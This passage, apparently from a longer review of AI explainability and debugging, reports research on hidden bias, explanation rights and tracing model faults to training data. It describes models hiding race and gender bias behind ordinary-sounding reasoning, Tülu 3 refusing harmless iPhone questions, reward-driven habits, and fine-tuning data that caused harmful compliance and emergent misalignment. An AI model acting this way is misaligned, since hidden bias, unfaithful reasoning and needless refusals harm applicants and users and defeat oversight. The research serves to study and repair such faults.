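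Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more like one that an employer might write, adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone.)

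Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. One possible cause was the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but deleting it left gaps of a similar size. The figures above are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. So an employer who finds no bias with one prompt can't assume there will be none with a slightly different one.

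The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any justification. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has been trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned it, so a rejected candidate who asked for the model's reasons would have received an ordinary-sounding paragraph about experience and skills. Some of those 63 may have been borderline cases that any small edit would have changed, but that would not produce a consistent gap in one direction.

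Removing names would not have solved the problem either. In another test, the team added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and similar in location and academic standing. A college's name also carries other information, such as prestige, so this result alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

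Better evidence comes from editing the models' internal activity. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activity on texts about Black people and on texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They rescaled it to allow for how much each neuron normally varies and gave it a length of 1. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model read a résumé, they replaced its activity v at every word with

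v − (v · u − b) × u

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If those averages are 3 and 1, b is 2. A résumé that scores 2.8 along the direction moves to 2, and so does every other résumé, while activity in all perpendicular directions stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios that signalled race through names or stated it directly, so the models were probably inferring race from the colleges. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

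This repair is more dependable than an instruction, but it needs access to the model's internals, so most employers who use a commercial model couldn't apply it. It also removes only what lies along the chosen directions, and a model might represent the same attribute in a more complicated way. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions, covered only two races and two genders, and used models that are no longer current, so their exact figures are a poor guide to hiring today. The edit also doesn't explain how training gave the models this preference.

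### The right to an explanation in the EU

Most people who lose a job or a loan to an automated decision can't run a paired test, but in the European Union they can ask for an explanation. The main ruling on what they should be told involved a customer in Austria, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. But the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

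In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The right applies to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, and the court derived the content of the explanation from that purpose:

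- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how.
- The description must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance for all such cases.

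The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, and the second point means that simply printing the network's weights is not enough. The court suggested that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which might satisfy both requirements.

The AI Act adds a second right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people demand an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness. The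 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The right to explanation in Article 86 has a start date of 2 August 2026, which the July 2026 amendments did not postpone. However, the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, ai-act-law.eu). A lender could argue that nobody can invoke the right before then, because no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring and that legislators chose to leave Article 86 alone. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on the right that would make explanations meaningful and connect them to some means of redress.

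### SHAP lists and counterfactual explanations

The court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, a statement such as "with $3,000 more income, the lender would have approved the loan". Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed these in 2017. A program searches for an input that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. It can do this just by running the model, without examining its internal workings.

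The lender's network gave its refused applicant 37 points, 13 short of approval. Compared with someone on the same income who had no debt or missed payments, her SHAP scores were −31.5 for debt, −7.5 for missed payments and 0 for income. Any one of these changes would have led to approval:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 52 |
| A debt of $15,000 instead of $20,000 | 50.5 |
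| An income of $82,000 instead of $60,000 | 50.2 |

The SHAP list divides the gap between her and the comparison applicant, but she could not have worked out any of these changes from it. It ranks missed payments far below debt and gives income a score of zero, although either one fewer missed payment or a higher income would have reversed the decision. The counterfactuals are easier to understand and to check, since anyone with access to the network can enter the new values and see the result.

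But the main weakness of a single counterfactual, as the three rows show, is that somebody has to choose it. The usual rule is to pick the smallest change, but there is no neutral way to decide whether one missed payment is smaller than $5,000 of debt. A lender that wants to avoid discussing how it treats missed payments can truthfully report only the row about income. Huang and Grote, following Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, call this "explanation hacking".

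Nor is a counterfactual a plan. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and a better-paid job might change other inputs too.

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a different decision next time, which is different from grounds for contesting the last one. Recourse has to concern things people can change, such as debt, while the grounds for a complaint are often things like race or age that they can't. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and a company that offers only recourse implies that the applicant is the one who needs to change.

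### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations cannot show this, even to someone with perfectly sound intuitions. They suppose that a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold, say 80%. A refusal is wrong if the true chance for people with the applicant's data is above 80% and the model's estimate is not.

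Suppose a counterfactual shows that an applicant almost identical to a rejected one would have been approved, because the model's estimates for the two, 81% and 79%, fall on either side of the cutoff. If both applicants deserve the same decision, one of the model's decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the rejection.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that, counterintuitively, asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment. The true chances might be 60% for a loan of $10,000 and 58% for one of $11,000, while the model estimates 60% and 62%. The model is wrong about the larger loan, but it should still refuse both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results in general and extend them to Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a decision almost always stays the same. In each case, the conflict with intuition shows only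 that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. This is a weak criticism, since most models make errors somewhere.

They propose three better kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the lender trains 100 networks by the same process, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A network drawn at random from this process therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
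- **Incorrect data.** If the applicant can prove that she missed only one payment, the lender can enter the right number and get a score of 52. Unless it doubts its own network, it has to reverse the refusal.
- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating may have dated drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with additional evidence than without it.

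The second kind of evidence is easily the strongest. The first is weaker than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares and so can't exceed 50%. It is a good reason to have a person review the case, but it can't by itself show that the refusal was probably wrong. The third is sound in principle but leaves the applicant and the lender to negotiate over what the new evidence is worth. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds.

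Huang and Grote defend a more modest role for counterfactuals, which is to provide enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision rather than enough to overturn it. By that standard, a model's error on a similar case may be useful evidence. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan, probably because vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so he has a specific reason to think that the pattern does not apply to him.

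They acknowledge that this often fails. Yaojun needs to know a fair amount of medicine to make his argument. In another case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it named a debt-to-income ratio that she already meets, but it might name something else. Showing her the record and asking whether it is right would be simpler and more reliable.

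Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This makes explanation hacking harder, since the applicant chooses the questions. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable.

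The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both argue that people should be able to see their data and query the model, and that one explanation chosen by the company is not enough. The clearest case for counterfactuals is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If a company rejected a candidate but would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds for complaint whether or not he was the best person for the job. The counterfactual concerns his own application rather than a neighbouring one, and it is wrong for the decision to depend on his race.

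That argument works only if the model has race as an input or can infer it from something the candidate can change in a query. In the river example, a refused applicant from group B could ask what would have happened with an address north of the river, and learn that she would have got the loan. She could not ask about her group, because it is not an input to the network. Only someone with the records of many applicants could discover that the rule refuses 80% of her group and 20% of the other.

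## Tracing errors back to training data

A lender that discovers such a rule in its network will want to remove it. If a typing error made the linear credit score subtract 21 points for each missed payment instead of 12, an engineer could find the wrong number, correct it and run the score again. A network's fault is harder to repair because the code that trains and runs the network works as intended, and the fault is in the combined effect of a great many weights. Li and colleagues point out that a change to any one weight has no clear connection to a particular piece of knowledge.

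People choose the examples and rewards used to train a network, so these are the closest thing it has to source code. Debugging a network means finding which of them caused the unwanted behaviour and changing them. The best available proof of the cause is counterfactual retraining, in which researchers retrain the network with the suspected examples or rewards changed, and compare the result with a control retrained after random changes of the same size. Without the control, they couldn't rule out that the behaviour faded by chance or because the network had less training.

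### Goblins and a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one fault through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" 52%. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

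ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

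The team suspected the rewards, so they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the model's outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. A reward unaffected by creature mentions should have done so in about half.

Training applied this reward only alongside the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained goblins, so the model wrote more of them, and some of its answers then became demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of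 the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex.

In its published account, OpenAI relies on counts and comparisons and mentions no influence scores. Counting worked well because the symptom was an unusual word. There is good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but OpenAI reports no controlled retraining, such as training the same model with and without that reward, so it is unclear how much of the habit the reward caused. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but removing instructions to be playful would probably have lowered the count regardless of the reward's effect.

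Counting helps less when the cause isn't apparent from the symptom. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a tool that trains Claude to describe its own internal activity in words helped researchers find the training data responsible. The prompts in that data had been translated into English, but the answers were still in the original language.

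### Mislabelled preferences in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri did retrain the model they studied, OLMo 2. By clustering user prompts and preference pairs by internal activity, they found a safety failure that nobody had been looking for. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the prompt also contained something harmless and unrelated. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, whereas it almost never did before preference training.

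In many of the pairs at the top of their ranking, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused, which suggested a cause. These pairs were an unintended result of how the developers built the dataset. For each prompt, they collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The answer with the highest grade became the accepted one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. When GPT-4o gave the top grade to a compliant answer and the random answer was a refusal, the pair trained OLMo 2 to prefer compliance.

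Xiao and Aranguri tried two repairs, removing the suspect pairs and switching their labels so that training favoured the refusal. Each time, they repeated the preference training from the same starting checkpoint. The table gives the share of harmful answers afterwards:

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
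| Activity ranking | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradient method | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language model judging toxicity | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the activity ranking cut the failure by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. The ranking cost less than a tenth as much as either the gradient method or the judge.

The 78% is less impressive than it looks, because switching 30,000 random pairs cut the failure by 35%. A likely reason is that so many wrong labels weaken everything preference training teaches, including this failure. Switching also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to between 68% and 70%, whichever pairs the team switched, whereas removing pairs left the score about the same.

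When only 3,000 pairs were removed, both the judge and the gradient method did better than the activity ranking. But differences of about a percentage point between methods mean little, because the published error margins cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, and random removals of different sizes gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%.

Removing all the data from the worst source models was a cruder repair, but it reduced harmful answers the most. Some of the 20 source models had an unusually large share of their accepted answers among the 3,000 most suspect pairs. Xiao and Aranguri used a variant of their ranking to pick the four worst models, and removing their data brought harmful answers down to 1.17% without hurting performance in mathematics. A team building a dataset may find a ranking of sources more useful than a list of pairs, because it shows which sources to check.

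### Habits that come with a dataset

A careful reader would recognise a mislabelled pair as an error, but examples that are each reasonable by themselves can also cause problems as a collection. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each with its own purpose, and that models also learn the incidental patterns in each one.

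They studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released all the training data, including about 940,000 fine-tuning examples. It sometimes wrote computer code in reply to ordinary requests in formal language. Their tracing tool, TURF, looks for the cause in four steps:

1. In advance, a language model describes every training prompt and every answer in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". A program sorts the phrases about prompts into 25,000 clusters with similar meanings.
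2. A language model describes the faulty answer in the same way, without access to the definition of the fault. A second one, which has the definition, picks the phrases that best account for the fault.
3. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training answers and counts which clusters the corresponding prompts fall into.
4. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

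The trigger for the unwanted code was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

TURF finds only correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested some of its findings by training on altered data. One dataset was used to train Tülu 3 to challenge users who were wrong, and about 250 of its examples denied false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples reduced such errors, as did adding examples that accepted true claims. Removing the rest of the dataset also reduced them, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

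The clearest result involved a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 tended to put at the end of its answers to two-part mathematics problems. More than 100,000 training examples ended the same way. When the team deleted the phrase from all of them and retrained the model, the model never used it.

Some faults could be traced to the training data without a special tool. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search for that name turned up several refusals in the training data. A fault could also come from a small number of examples. Tülu 3 learned from only 220 examples that the Allen Institute had made it, but it sometimes claimed that the institute had made other companies' models as well.

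TURF searches only the supervised fine-tuning data. Later training sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened these habits, and the team could not predict which. The tool also depends on features a language model can describe, so it would not help with subliminal learning, where the training text looks unrelated to the behaviour.

### Bad advice and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen with models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. One explanation is that the network already represents a malicious character from earlier training, and that strengthening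 this character is an easy way to lower the loss on the new data.

If so, some bad examples may strengthen it more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had another language model judge the answers. About 45% were misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning.

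The team used EK-FAC to score each training example's influence, with a query that contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each way of choosing which to remove. Removing a random fifth left misalignment near 45%. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A model trained on only the least influential examples still became misaligned, but these examples apparently diluted the effect of the rest.

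The ranking was informative across its whole range. When the team trained models on separate tenths of the data, misalignment was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential. This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can predict the results of retraining for groups of examples. Part of the difference may reflect how well the examples taught the task; after training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, instead of about 95%.

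It is much less clear why some examples matter more, and Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. One of the most influential examples was an answer advising a landscaper who wanted to move into interior design to spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the least influential was an answer recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

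The most influential examples also differed between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for a set of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo 3's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using its own, so a developer can't just publish a list of dangerous examples for everyone to delete.

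Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a similar problem with insecure code. They measured how closely the gradients of training examples matched those of a model's misaligned answers. For a misaligned version of the model Mistral, a random piece of insecure code matched better than a random piece of secure code 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a misaligned version of Qwen, the figure was 60%. When they used Qwen to compute the gradients of Mistral's misaligned answers, the figure was 25%, so a developer using those scores would mostly have suspected the secure code.

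Influence scores are of limited use for fixing the model here, since removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left about 40% of answers misaligned. A developer who recognised the data as bad advice would delete all of it, and WildGuard, a language model trained to detect harmful text, could identify most of it. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. Removing the fifth of the bad examples that it rated most harmful made no significant difference, so it was a poor guide to which of them contributed most to misalignment.

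Simple filters have done well on real data too. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They used their fastest method, the vector filter, to select the safest 5% of the conversations. A model trained on these alone also scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. The vector filter was less reliable when the training data had little in common with the behaviour. It sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples in a set of mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes.

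### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when the data look harmless. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 100 such examples, selected by their gradients. The model then gave harmful answers in more than 70% of attempts to elicit them, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. They simplified LoRIF, one of the methods that store compressed gradients, by dropping its correction for curvature and computing gradients for only the last four blocks of layers. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, scoring all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the fifth of the data whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and fine-tuned four larger models on the rest. The table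 shows how often an automated attack then succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth chosen by a language model judge removed | Fifth chosen by gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
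| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter did best for every model, and the filtered models mostly performed about as well on tests of general ability as models trained on all the data. Gradient scores from one small Qwen model also worked for the Llama and OLMo models, although Qwen's gradients had been misleading about Mistral's answers in the insecure-code experiment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a less model-specific trace than emergent misalignment does.

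The comparison with the judge is closer than the table suggests. The team also tried removing other amounts of data on the smaller Llama model. With a tenth removed, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after the judge's filtering and 33.7% after the gradient filtering, a difference within the margin of error. Removing more than that made the judge's filtering worse, while the gradient filtering kept improving up to a fifth. With two-fifths removed, neither filter did better than using all the data.

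These results show that the removed fifth as a whole made the models easier to attack, but not which kinds of example were responsible. The filter removed a disproportionate number of examples with Python error messages from one mathematics dataset, and elsewhere it tended to remove simple coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, but they did not retrain with only the error messages removed to test their effect. The filter also removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a set of safety-training examples, including at least one plain refusal of a harmful request, so some of the removed examples probably did not weaken the models' refusals.

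### Access, retraining and simpler filters

| Investigation | Access it needed | What retraining confirmed | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Usage counts, rewards, training outputs and fine-tuning data | Nothing reported | Word counts were the main method |
| OLMo 2 | Preference pairs and the model before and after preference training | The highest-ranked pairs contributed to the failure | A language model judge did better for a small removal, but cost more |
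| Tülu 3's habits | Text of the fine-tuning data and the model's answers | The cause of the false denials and the stock phrase | Keyword search was enough for the iPhone 13 |
| Bad advice | The examples and the fine-tuned model's gradients | Influential examples caused more misalignment as a group | A harmfulness filter worked on mixed data, but was worse at ranking bad examples |
| Weakened safety | The fine-tuning data, a small model and a set of unsafe answers | The removed fifth contributed as a whole | A judge did about as well up to a tenth of the data |

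Redundancy also limits what retraining can reveal. In OLMo 2, removing the 3,000 pairs that the judge considered worst, less than 1% of the data, cut the failure by about half. But in the bad-advice experiment, removing a fifth of the data lowered misalignment by only about five percentage points, because all the remaining examples were bad advice too. A small change after retraining therefore doesn't rule out that the removed examples contributed to the fault. None of these studies showed that a single example was responsible for a fault.

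The methods that need little compute worked when the fault had a visible marker, such as a creature's name, or when the bad examples looked harmful. A sensible investigation would start with a word search and a harmfulness filter, then turn to gradients or the model's internal activity if those found nothing. In either case, developers should retrain on the repaired data before concluding that they have found the cause. Retraining is reasonable when the fault comes from fine-tuning a small model, but a fault from pretraining would require repeating the stage that uses the most compute.

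All of these investigations required the training data. Xiao and Aranguri write that they chose OLMo 2 because no other recent, competitive family of open models came with the data and checkpoints they needed. Murray and colleagues also tested commercial models. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. This error closely resembles Tülu 3's denial of true facts about inventions, but Murray and colleagues could not trace it because Anthropic has not released the training data.
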